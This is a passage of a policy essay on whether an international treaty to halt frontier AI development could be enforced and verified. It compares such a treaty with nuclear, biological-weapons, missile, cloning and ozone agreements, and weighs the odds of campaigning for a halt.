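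He described force that governments would use after they had made an agreement. He clearly meant it to apply to countries that had not signed, which goes beyond enforcing a treaty on its members. He did not call for anyone to bomb anything in 2023, suggest that private citizens should use force, or propose nuclear strikes.

Online readers of the article disagreed on that point. Some called the plan ordinary, arguing that a state that ignored the ban on biological weapons would expect retaliation whether or not it had signed, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. One critic thought the plan made sense only for someone as sure of catastrophe as Yudkowsky, and called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. Another reader took "rogue" to mean a private group or terrorist cell, but such a group would still be on some country's territory.

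Defenders pointed to two Israeli raids, on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, which did not lead to wider war. Historians dispute whether the first raid slowed Iraq's weapons programme or drove it underground. The raids support the idea that strong states can sometimes destroy a weak state's facility without a war. But neither target belonged to a nuclear power, so they are not evidence of what would happen after a strike on China or the United States.

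For those two, the realistic penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes development. No court or army enforced the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Each side could leave, and kept to the treaties as long as it thought it was better off inside them. This can work for AI if inspectors notice cheating early enough. If a forbidden run takes five months and the other government finds out after two, the cheating state has gained little and lost the agreement. If the run takes three weeks, it is over before the other government finds out. A state's refusal to admit inspectors can itself count as evidence, as it does in nuclear inspections.

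Governments can use milder measures against everyone else, such as withholding chips and spare parts, closing their markets, or imposing sanctions. A country that depends on imported hardware would probably give in long before anyone discussed airstrikes.

### Earlier prohibitions

Advocates of a halt and their critics both appeal to earlier treaties, most often the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It opened for signature in 1968. Leaders had feared that a couple of dozen countries would soon have the bomb, but nine have it today. A bomb, like frontier AI, needs a scarce physical input that few countries can make and that inspectors can track. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as proof that a scare can push even enemies into cooperating. But the treaty came six years after that crisis. A halt agreed six years after the Hugging Face attack would come in 2032, the year in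 which MIRI's median researcher expected AGI.

The treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, whereas an AI halt would have to bind the leaders first. Nuclear warheads earn no money, while companies sell each new AI model to millions of customers. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew and then tested a bomb in 2006, which shows that a determined government can leave such an agreement and build the weapon anyway. The world has survived one more nuclear state, but if MIRI is right, it would not survive one secret superintelligence.

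Anthropic's example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors spent years at the gates of each other's missile factories. It shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks, although the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. The Fudan researchers reply that missiles changed slowly, while AI companies replace their models every few weeks or months, so several generations of models would pass before diplomats finished negotiating. That is a good argument against a treaty that describes particular models, but a limit on chips or FLOP would stay useful for longer if somebody kept lowering it.

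The sceptics' strongest example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three sponsors, but afterwards secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious for years but had no proof, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992.

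Biological weapons are hard to police because a small laboratory can make them with equipment that has peaceful uses. Frontier AI training is easier to police as long as it needs 100,000 chips. As methods improve, policing AI will become less like policing uranium enrichment and more like policing biological weapons, and a treaty that worked well in its third year might work no better than the Biological Weapons Convention by its fifteenth. The convention also failed because it had no way to verify compliance, so its failure is a better reason to develop verification tools than to give up on a treaty.

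Human cloning has no binding worldwide treaty, only national bans and a strong taboo, yet nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Cloning offers little profit and no military use, and most scientists find it repugnant. AI companies, by contrast, have raised hundreds of billions of dollars, and many of their researchers think superintelligence would be wonderful. Cloning still shows that a taboo inside a profession can stop work that inspectors would miss. The number of AI laboratory employees now asking for limits suggests that such a taboo could form, though it hasn't yet.

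The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most successful of them all. Every UN member joined, and governments have phased out about 99% of the substances. Members tightened the limits over time, restricted trade with outsiders and paid poorer countries to switch. In 2018 scientists found signs that someone was making a banned gas. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Macron's condition for market access works like the trade restrictions, and Guterres's proposed fund for poorer countries' AI works like the payments.

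The Montreal Protocol banned ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers could replace and that gave no country a decisive military advantage. A halt would have to offer something in place of superintelligence, such as narrow medical AI or Yoshua Bengio's proposed system that explains without acting. Monitors also could not find secret training runs by sampling the atmosphere, as they can with the banned chemicals.

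### Whether low odds are good enough

MIRI considers a treaty more likely to work than its other options, but does not claim that one is likely. Holliday, who helped design the chip proposal, says political willingness may be the hardest part, but told Nautilus that it might change within months if attacks by AI crippled important infrastructure. Governments would then use whatever plan was ready. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification has helped bring about agreements before, so verification tools might create some of the political will they depend on.

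This reply is sound only if the alternatives are worse. Someone might put the risk at 50%, think a halt would cut it to 20%, and give the campaign for one a 5% chance of success. By those estimates, the campaign would lower the expected risk by 1.5 percentage points. If the same effort had a 40% chance of winning mandatory checkpoints that cut the risk to 45%, it would lower the expected risk by 2 points. Yudkowsky thinks checkpoints would achieve almost nothing, so for him a halt is the better choice even at a 5% chance of success, but for Amodei it isn't.

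Sceptics also worry about the political effects of demanding a halt. One reader of the *TIME* article expected its demand to alienate people who were sympathetic to alignment research but still wanted to use AI. Support for restrictions has grown since, so the damage was probably smaller than feared. Leicht worries that a campaign for a pause uses up political effort that could have won something more modest, and this is harder to dismiss while Trump can veto any bill. For the next two years, an American campaign might do better to aim at hearings, inspection powers and the talks with China, and leave the treaty for later.

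How much money campaigners would waste if they failed to get a halt also depends on what they spend it on. Chip registries, trained inspectors and tamper-proof processors would be useful for an indefinite treaty, a temporary pause, Amodei's pacing between countries and the deterrence scheme, which needs each state to see what the other is building, so money spent on them would not be wasted if governments never agreed to a halt. Persuading the public that only a worldwide shutdown will do would be useful in far fewer of these cases.
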